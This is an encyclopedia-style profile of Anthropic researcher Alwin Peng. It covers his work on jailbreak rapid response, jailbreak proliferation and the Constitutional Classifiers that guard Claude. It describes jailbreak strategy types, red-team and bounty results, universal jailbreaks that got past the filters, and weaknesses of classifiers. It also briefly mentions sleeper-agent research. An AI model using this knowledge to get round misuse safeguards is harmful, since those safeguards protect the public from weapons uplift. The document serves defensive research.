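# Alwin Peng: research on jailbreak defenses and misuse safeguards at Anthropic

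## From the MATS program to Anthropic in 2024

Alwin Peng is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He works on defenses that stop people from getting harmful help from chatbots. He was first author of *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024), which proposed that AI companies watch for new attacks and update their defenses after seeing only a few examples. He began that work in MATS, a program that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He has since worked on the filters that guard Claude and mentored junior researchers.

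He is easy to confuse in author lists with Andi Peng, another Anthropic researcher. According to MATS's *Andi Peng* page, she leads the company's national security safety evaluations and is a doctoral student at MIT.

### Jailbreaks and the fear of misuse

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and some of what it learns could help someone hurt people. Developers therefore train it further to be useful and to refuse harmful requests. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Some developers use another AI model for part of the comparing. After this training, a chatbot will normally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

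Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, whose paper appears on MATS's *Winter 2024* page, argue that a model's later training mostly suppresses unwanted abilities rather than removing them, which would explain why people keep finding ways to bring them back. One of those ways is a jailbreak, which means prompting a model so that it gives harmful help its developers trained it to refuse.

Many jailbreaks do little damage, such as those that get a chatbot to repeat a swear word. AI companies worry more about jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison notes that these threats are a frequent subject of safety research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few of the people who might want to use such a weapon know how to make one, and a capable model could supply part of the missing expertise, so the risk grows as models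 improve. By the end of 2023, both companies had published commitments to limit catastrophic misuse, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework.

Making a weapon requires answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works once is of limited use to an attacker. Researchers worry more about a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to most questions in a domain. When Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its filters, it gave them ten forbidden questions. According to Willison, an attack counted as universal only if it got the guarded model to answer all ten in detail.

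The US government has since acted against a model over a much narrower jailbreak. On June 12, 2026, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. It believed the cause was a jailbreak of Fable 5. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Anthropic called this a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

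By 2024 the record of attempts to build a jailbreak-proof model was poor. Peng and colleagues cited representation rerouting, which changes a model's internal processing to stop it from producing harmful output. People publicly broke it within hours of its release. Peng and colleagues feared a repeat of computer vision, where researchers had tried to stop deliberately altered pictures from fooling image-recognition systems. After a decade of work and thousands of papers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini saw only "limited progress".

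### Training a model to refuse, and putting a classifier around it

Refusal training puts the defense inside the chatbot. The same network reads the request and decides whether to answer it, so a prompt that misleads the network gets the harmful answer. A classifier is a separate model that only scores text as harmful or harmless. The company runs it alongside the chatbot. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the message, whatever the chatbot would have done with it.

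An attacker then has to get past both the classifier and the chatbot with the same prompt. The company can retrain or replace the classifier without changing the chatbot. This takes far less work than training a new version of the chatbot, so the company can respond quickly to a new jailbreak.

A classifier can check a chatbot's input or its output. An input classifier checks the user's message before the chatbot answers. It adds very little delay, and the chatbot can still show its answer word by word as it writes. Peng and colleagues name two existing input classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Prompt Shield, which was introduced ahead of the 2024 US elections. Input classifiers check only the request, which is a weakness because many jailbreaks disguise harmful requests as innocent ones.

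An output classifier reads the chatbot's answer, where harmful content is harder to disguise because it has to appear in some form. This usually adds a delay, since the user has to wait if the classifier needs the whole answer before judging it. Anthropic's later classifiers avoid most of this wait by scoring the answer again at each token (a word or a piece of one) and cutting it off partway if it turns harmful, as the company's researchers explain in a passage quoted by Willison.

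Every classifier misses some harmful messages and flags some harmless ones, and whoever runs it chooses the balance by adjusting the threshold. Researchers usually report both the attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, and the refusal rate, which is the share of requests the system declines. They need both because a filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use the product. Refusals of harmless requests are errors that affect ordinary users, and even a low rate matters because nearly all of a popular chatbot's traffic is innocent. If a chatbot receives a million harmless messages a day, refusing 1 percent of them means 10,000 wrong refusals daily.

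### MATS in 2024

MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. In spring 2024 it described itself as an independent research and educational seminar program. It ran in Berkeley, California, with support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and its past funders included the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Its stated purpose was to find and train people who could reduce the risks from unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't behave as its makers intend. Participants, then called "scholars" and now "fellows", spent ten weeks doing research under a mentor and attending talks and workshops. The program had supported 213 scholars since late 2021, and Anthropic was among the employers that had later hired some of them.

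Applicants chose the mentors they wanted to work with and solved problems set by those mentors, some of which could take about ten hours. MATS wanted people who had already done technical or governance research, ideally at postgraduate level, but it encouraged others to apply and had admitted several who did not expect to get in. Admission is therefore weak evidence of what degrees a participant held.

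MATS ran more than one group that year. The winter program of 2023-24 had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. It also brought in research managers, who checked on scholars' progress every week and reported to the mentors. Scholars earned $30 an hour, down from $40. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues attribute the cut to feedback from alumni. A four-month extension ran from April 1 to July 25, with 36 scholars working in London, in Berkeley or remotely, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. The summer program ran from June 17 to August 23 and had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, according to *Jiaxin Wen*, MATS's profile of one of those scholars. The program has since grown to 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page.

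It is not certain which of these groups Peng belonged to. MATS names him as a fellow in its entry for the paper by Peng and colleagues, but gives no cohort or stream (the group of scholars around a particular mentor). One of the attacks in the paper's experiments is a technique that Microsoft described on June 26, 2024, so part of the work happened after that date, and the authors were still looking up web pages for their reference list on September 29 and 30. These dates fit the summer program well, though they would also fit someone finishing the spring extension. Ethan Perez of Anthropic, one of Peng's coauthors, was a summer mentor in the track that MATS called "Oversight + control". So was Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, whom the authors thank for advice on the project's direction. Peng was most likely in the summer 2024 program under Perez, though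 this is inferred from dates and names.

### The move to Anthropic

There is good evidence that Peng began the project as a MATS participant and was working at Anthropic when the paper came out in November 2024. The first page lists an Anthropic affiliation and contact address for him, and a note to his name reads "Work started during MATS". The acknowledgments name MATS, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic as his funders. If he was in the summer cohort, he moved to Anthropic within about three months of the cohort's end.

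The available evidence does not establish when Peng started at Anthropic or what his first position was. Affiliation lines do not give job titles, and people on temporary contracts list their host organization there just as permanent staff do. The acknowledgments give no dates for the funding, so they cannot show when Anthropic began to pay him, or for what. Neither Peng nor any institution appears to have published an account of his education or his work before MATS.

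### The coauthors

Peng wrote the paper with four people who had all worked on the behavior or safety of language models. One of them, Julian Michael, was at New York University. In 2023 he was the last author of a paper, written with Jacob Pfau and others, on searching for inputs that make a language model produce a chosen behavior.

Henry Sleight was at MATS and reviewed its winter program with Rocket and colleagues. He and Perez also co-wrote a paper with Sheshadri and colleagues that tests a defense called latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers attack a model with hostile prompts and train it to withstand them. Sheshadri and colleagues instead alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to answer. They push these toward a particular harmful behavior and train the model to behave well despite the push. This made models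 more resistant to jailbreaks than a strong earlier method did, while using orders of magnitude less computing. Like ordinary adversarial training, it builds the defense into the model in advance, and Peng's paper offered an alternative to that approach.

Perez has the longest record of the four in this field. He wrote his doctoral thesis at New York University on correcting undesirable behavior in language models and joined Anthropic in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* page. Before that he spent time at DeepMind, Facebook AI Research and Google, among other places, according to the profile *Ethan Perez* from the research organization FAR.AI. In 2022 he was first author of a paper on automated red teaming, in which one language model writes test questions that expose another's failures. Peng's paper borrows from that idea, using a language model to write variants of a jailbreak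 already seen.

Earlier in his time at Anthropic, Perez led a team on what MATS's *Aligning Language Models* page calls model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it under controlled conditions. One well-known example is his work on sleeper agents, models that behave well until a particular cue triggers hidden bad behavior. He later led the company's adversarial robustness team, according to 80,000 Hours. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks, so Peng's paper falls within that team's subject. According to MATS's *Ethan Perez* page, Perez's team at Anthropic now works on adversarial robustness and on AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to.

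Mrinank Sharma, the last-named author, was the paper's contact together with Peng. He had been at Anthropic since 2023, and he and Perez had both co-written an April 2024 paper that described a new type of jailbreak. From early 2025 he led the company's new Safeguards Research Team. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, lists the work Sharma singled out from those years: research into the causes of sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear), defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

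Sharma resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning of a world "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He said he would move back to the UK and work on poetry, according to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*.

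## The 2024 paper on responding to new jailbreaks

Given the poor record of jailbreak defenses, Peng and colleagues proposed that a company should expect some jailbreaks to succeed and concentrate on stopping further attacks of the same kind. They called this jailbreak rapid response.

A company that waited for an unbreakable defense might wait many years while its models grew more capable. A company can still make its fixed defenses as strong as possible, since a strong filter leaves fewer jailbreaks to respond to.

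Later results support their doubts about fixed defenses. In tests described in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama Guard blocked 72 percent of plainly worded harmful prompts. When the testers rewrote those prompts using three kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data, it blocked 50, 20 and 12 percent. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

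### RapidResponseBench

To test whether a few examples are enough to adapt a defense, the authors built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, and published its code. It simulates a company that has just seen its first successful attacks of a certain kind. The benchmark gives a defense a small number of those attacks to learn from, then tests it on new ones.

The benchmark uses six existing jailbreak strategies. Some disguise the harmful request, for example by encoding it or placing it inside another task. Others lead up to it over a long conversation, fill the prompt with examples of bad behavior, tell the chatbot to follow different rules, or have a second language model rewrite the prompt until it works. Each strategy also has a variant that isn't used to adapt the defense. The variant represents how an attacker might change a jailbreak after noticing that it has stopped working.

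The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection. The authors used 100 of them to produce the attacks that a defense may learn from, another 100 to test it on the same strategies, and 100 more to test it on the variants. The three sets share no requests, so a defense cannot do well just by memorizing forbidden topics.

The target chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two much smaller open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, screened the inputs to all three. A larger Llama model judged whether an attack had obtained a harmful answer.

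The authors assumed that a company can recognize a harmful answer afterwards, but not in time to stop it. This assumption is realistic if a thorough check is too slow or too expensive to run while the user waits. The benchmark therefore also depends on the assumption that the company notices the jailbreak, which may not hold in practice.

To measure how often each updated system wrongly refused ordinary users, the authors ran it on WildChat, a public collection of messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. Its creators had filtered out inappropriate messages, so a refusal here is usually a mistake.

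### Jailbreak proliferation

A single example is very little to train a classifier on. The authors addressed this with jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model generates many similar jailbreaks from one observed jailbreak.

The company takes a jailbreak that succeeded, picks a different harmful request, and gives both to a language model; the paper used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The model first summarizes the strategy behind the jailbreak and then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy to the new request. The authors did this 1,000 times for each strategy, spreading the attempts evenly over many harmful requests. This produced about 6,000 jailbreaks for each of the two smaller chatbots and about 5,000 for GPT-4o, because one of the six strategies had never worked on GPT-4o.

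Proliferation generates attacks similar to one that someone has already used, to help a defense recognize that kind of attack. Automated red teaming, the subject of Perez's 2022 paper, instead looks for attacks unlike those already known.

Many of the generated prompts were faulty. In one case the model was supposed to adapt a jailbreak to a request for bomb-making instructions, but it wrote a prompt asking for a household device that could warn a community in an emergency. The best defense did well despite such errors in its training data.

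### The five defenses

The authors tried five ways of using the generated jailbreaks:

- Regular expressions are search patterns for text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a pattern for each known jailbreak, and a program checks that the pattern matches the jailbreak and doesn't match any of a set of harmless messages. Claude gets up to five attempts. The system then blocks every message that fits at least one pattern.
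- Guard fine-tuning trains the input classifier further, using the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless messages. The authors used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network as it was. After one pass through the data, they set the blocking threshold so that the system would refuse the same share of messages as before.
- The embedding method converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A logistic regression, which is one of the simplest statistical classifiers, then learns to tell jailbreaks from harmless messages by those numbers. Each harmless message counts five times as much as a jailbreak in this training.
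- The few-shot guard doesn't train anything. When a message arrives, the system finds the five known jailbreaks that most resemble it and shows them to the input classifier as examples.
- The defense prompt is a short text that the system adds to the user's message to remind the chatbot of its principles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet revises the text until it stops a known jailbreak without making the chatbot refuse a similar harmless request.

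### Results after one example of each strategy

Guard fine-tuning worked best. Given one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6 percent on those strategies and 93.6 percent on the variants.

The paper's abstract gives the same results as reductions by factors of more than 240 and, on the variants, more than 15. A 240-fold reduction is 99.58 percent, which rounds to 99.6. A 93.6 percent reduction on the variants leaves 6.4 percent of the original successes, or about 1 in 15.6.

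These are reductions relative to the earlier success rate, so they don't directly measure how often attacks still got through. If a jailbreak and its variant had each worked in 250 out of 500 attempts before the update, the jailbreak would work about once in 500 attempts afterward, and the variant about 16 times. An attacker who is willing to make changes therefore still has a real chance of success, and can try again with little effort.

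Regular expressions also did well on the strategies already seen, with a more than 15-fold reduction, but were much weaker on the variants, as expected of a method that matches particular strings of text. The embedding method had the same weakness. The few-shot guard held up better, and the defense prompt sometimes did better on the variants than on the original attacks.

All five methods made the systems refuse more WildChat messages. Guard fine-tuning caused only a minimal increase, but it had an advantage in this test because the harmless messages in its training data also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier had partly become better at judging WildChat messages in particular. A company whose users ask about other things, such as advanced biology, might see more wrong refusals.

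The authors then measured how much of the success was due to proliferation. They gave each defense one example per strategy and varied the number of generated jailbreaks from 0 to 1,000. For the zero case, they repeated the observed jailbreak until the dataset was as large as the full one, so that any difference in results would come from the variety of the examples rather than the amount of training. With guard fine-tuning, the average attack success rate across both test sets fell from 12 percent without proliferation to about 1.3 percent with 1,000 attempts. Proliferation roughly halved the attack success rates for the regular expression and embedding defenses, but improved the defense prompt very little.

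Using a stronger model to write the jailbreaks helped less consistently. The authors compared models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest lowered attack success by about 40 percent for guard fine-tuning, though some steps up in capability brought no improvement, and the other defenses gained little. Going from no generated examples to 1,000 per strategy lowered attack success by almost 90 percent. A company that needs to respond quickly can therefore use a model it already has to generate more examples.

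### Whether a fast response is fast enough

Even with good benchmark results, rapid response can prevent a catastrophe only if the company finds and fixes a jailbreak before anyone does serious damage with it. Peng and colleagues set out the conditions under which they thought this was likely.

A company can learn of a jailbreak from a report or by finding it in its own traffic. The authors recommended both monitoring and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They thought monitoring would help most if the majority of people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use similar strategies to malicious users. This is hard to check because someone who plans to build a weapon has a strong reason to keep a good jailbreak secret.

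Monitoring also has to cover all of a company's traffic. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on conversations through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so people on those platforms did not need a jailbreak to get past them. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

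Once a company knows about a jailbreak, it needs a procedure for testing and releasing the fix. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that gives itself one month to respond to an emerging risk. During that month it can improve its safeguards, and if the risk stays high, it can restrict access to the chatbot. A simulation of the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards and the developer can't find a fix, suggested that restricting access could still keep the risk low. This last resort would be very expensive for a widely used product.

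Rapid response suits dangers that require a long series of exchanges with the model. If a single answer were enough to cause a disaster, fixing the filter the next day would not help. Rapid response also works better if people try new jailbreaks on trivial requests first, because the company then gets a warning before anyone uses them for something dangerous.

Finally, the authors warned that attackers who knew how the method worked might design attacks around it, and they called for more research on this. The benchmark tests such adaptation only in part, because the authors fixed the variants in advance and nobody could probe an updated classifier and try again. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that attackers can target the automated retraining pipeline.

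### Use in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic made rapid response part of its safeguards about six months after the paper came out. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The level is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out.

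ASL-3 requires "rapid remediation", which means Anthropic has to show that it will find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) cites the paper by Peng and colleagues and calls the research "an important part of why we believe rapid remediation is feasible". It also names jailbreak proliferation as one of the techniques for reinforcing the classifiers.

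According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days. If an attack exposes a fundamental weakness, it may need to develop a new kind of defense, which could take weeks or months. To find jailbreaks, Anthropic pays bounties of up to $26,000, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and runs slower but more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and the company has used the result to improve its safeguards.

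Anthropic also tested proliferation on its own data, about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to guard Claude. It split the prompts into an earlier and a later half, generated variations on the earlier ones, and trained a classifier on them. On the later prompts, the attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days longer.

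This test was more realistic than RapidResponseBench, because the attacks came from people working against Anthropic's own classifiers, and the new classifier was trained on earlier attacks and tested on later ones. It was also easier in one respect, because the classifier had thousands of prompts to learn from instead of one per strategy. As in the benchmark, none of the attackers was responding to the updated defense. Anthropic expected that some future attacks would get around this kind of update entirely.

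The update also raised the classifier's false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it blocks, from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on a set of graduate-level biology questions. Anthropic thought it could probably limit this increase by adding harmless material on advanced biology to the training data.

How much protection this gives depends on how long an attacker needs the model's help. Anthropic expected that a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That would be too often if an attacker could learn how to make a weapon in one day, but Anthropic believes that an attacker would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so repeated fixes would keep interrupting the work. It says it is uncertain about this. Someone might obtain a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without further help, and the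 company says its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

Both ASL-3 documents came out with Opus 4, so they describe a plan and a test rather than experience with attacks on a released model under these protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still lists rapid response among the protections for ASL-3 models.

Anthropic responded in this way in June 2026 to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that Amazon researchers had found. By June 30, less than three weeks after the US government's order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to its announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't name the training method in the announcement, so the case is not evidence that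 it used proliferation.

After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and proposed using the grade to decide how urgently to respond. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at another company, Sangfor Technologies in Shenzhen, China. It generates training data from new threats and retrains a small filter within 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In its first two months as the company's main way of updating the filter, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over.

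Ming and colleagues' method needs at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique, whereas Peng and colleagues tested theirs with as few as one. But Ming and colleagues also generate harmless prompts in the same style as the jailbreaks, so that the filter learns not to block a message for its style alone. In the 2024 paper, the harmless training messages were ordinary WildChat queries.

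## Work on the classifiers that guard Claude, 2025 and 2026

Rapid response works by updating a classifier, so it needs a good one to start with. In October 2024, a month before Peng's paper came out, Anthropic published a plan for safeguarding more dangerous models. The plan called for classifiers to check prompts and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. Over the next 15 months, Peng was an author on three projects that built such classifiers and made them cheaper to run.

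### Peng's part in Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) introduced classifiers trained on synthetic data that language models generate from written rules. Of the paper's more than 40 authors, the first eight are listed as core contributors. Peng is the last of these eight and the only one not marked for equal contribution.

A note at the end of the paper lists Peng as one of six people who led the training of the classifiers and one of five who led the experiments on them. He also helped build the automated tests and the dashboards for viewing their results, and he helped frame and write the paper. The note does not list him among the people who built the data pipeline or ran the tests with outside attackers.

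After the paper came out, Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team and named Peng as one of nine members working under Sharma. The team worked on jailbreaks, automated red teaming and monitoring models for misuse.

### From written rules to a classifier

The process starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A list about chemistry, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model then removes any refusals.

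The team varied this text by translating it, rewording it and putting it in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. The team added harmless messages from contractors to reduce mistaken refusals.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry might learn to block the whole subject. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

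The team trained an input classifier and an output classifier this way. The input classifier learns to block harmful requests, as well as prompts that would make the chatbot's answer unreadable to the output classifier.

The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to judge an answer that is still being written, while the training labels apply only to complete answers. The team therefore trained it to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, with a label y that is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, training minimizes this loss:

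loss = λ · L_next + the sum, for t = 1 to T, of BCE(y, p_t)

p_t is the classifier's estimate, after token t, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. Every token adds a penalty, so the classifier has a lower total penalty if it recognizes a harmful answer early. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It helps keep the classifier from overfitting to the labels, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

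In use, the system stops the answer the first time the score passes the threshold, and it can't take that decision back. What matters is therefore the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then affects what the classifier learns. The team began with the separate scores and shifted gradually:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · (the highest score up to token t)

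In this formula s_t is the score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### The prototype and the later version

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and the paper's best-known results come from different ones.

The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 took an active part. They probably spent about 4,700 hours in total, but that estimate is uncertain, so the published figure is "more than 3,000".

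None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a universal jailbreak, and none showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The best attacker got answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's to six of the ten questions, counting all of that person's reports together. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

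This robustness came with too many refusals for any commercial product. The prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

For the later version, the team built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. The team tested it with automated attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques left out of the training data. Claude refused 14 percent of these 5,681 attacks on its own and more than 95 percent with the classifiers.

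The later version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent. The rise in refusals could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The narrow subject also helped keep false positives low. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 percent.

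Nobody in the paper's bounty program attacked the later version, so the thousands of hours of red teaming are evidence only about the prototype.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then let anyone try to break a system guarded by the classifiers. The challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, and had eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot.

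The system held for five days. On the last two days of the test, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally have used rapid response. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week. The universal jailbreak showed that the classifiers could not be the only defense.

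### Reusing the guarded model's computation

A separate classifier processes the whole conversation, even though the model it guards has already done so. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a classifier could reuse the model's computation. Peng is the second of nine authors, but the post has no contribution note, so his specific tasks are unknown.

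The cheapest method is a linear probe, which reads the activations that a layer of the network produces for each token. It multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The authors tried three kinds:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt. It can miss a harmful passage in a long, harmless text.
- The moving-average probe scores every token and keeps a running average in which the newest score counts for half. The highest value of this average is the final score.
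- The suffix probe adds a question about whether the prompt is harmful and reads the activations at the end of that question.

An invented example shows why the moving average helps. Suppose that three tokens in a row score 0.9 and the other 997 tokens in a prompt score 0. The average over the whole prompt is only 0.0027, but the moving average climbs to 0.45, then 0.68, then 0.79. A single token scoring 0.9 would raise it only to 0.45.

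The other method copies the model's last layer or last few layers and trains the copy as a classifier. The copy takes its input from the earlier layers of the guarded model, so it needs little extra computation. Because the original layers stay as they were, the chatbot's answers don't change.

The researchers trained all of these on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless, and compared them with separate classifiers built from smaller models. They tested how well each method caught jailbreaks at low false positive rates. The compute figures below are shares of the guarded model's computation. Several are illustrative because the true figures depend on confidential details of the model.

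| Method | Approximate cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier costing 25% |

Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The low-compute methods were also used to select which prompts a full-size classifier should read. Using the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer for this reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

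These results come from attacks that were not aimed at the new methods. Some of the test prompts came from people who had attacked the 2025 prototype and knew nothing about the probes. A probe might do worse against someone trying to fool it, partly because it depends on the same model that the attacker is manipulating. Putting a classifier that uses little compute first also creates a new weakness, since an attack that gets past it never reaches the stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues said that the methods needed red teaming before anyone could rely on them, and that small separate classifiers might have been more competitive with more training data.

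### Exchange classifiers and two-stage classifiers

The third project produced a system meant for everyday use, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), which later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Peng is again a core contributor. According to the paper's contribution note, Jerry Wei was in charge of the exchange and two-stage classifiers, with "substantial assistance" from Peng and Zihan Wang, and three other people were responsible for the probes.

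The original design classified prompts and answers separately. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this by getting the chatbot to write an answer that looked harmless without the prompt. An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the prompt and updates its classification as the answer grows.

Paid attackers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the original design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the original design's, but at the original rate attackers would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

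The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more compute than the original pair. To reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger one, which decides whether to block them. Because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, the first classifier can flag exchanges fairly readily without annoying users.

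This example is illustrative, but its proportions are close to those in the paper. Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3. Running the large one on 100 exchanges takes 300 units. If the small one reads all 100 and passes on 10, the total is 100 + 10 × 3 = 130 units, a reduction of 57 percent. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of the remaining compute, so the best way to reduce the total further is to make that stage use less.

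The actual two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated large classifier alone cut the cost threefold.

### Adding a probe

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which requires almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

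Like the output classifier of 2025, the probe was trained on labels for whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange begins innocently, ordinary training penalizes the probe for scoring the beginning as harmless. To avoid this, the team gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token would not cause a refusal.

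When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the combination caught more of them than a pair of separate classifiers that used more compute.

The paper compares all four systems, with costs relative to the original design:

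| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold cost reduction is relative to the single exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold. According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

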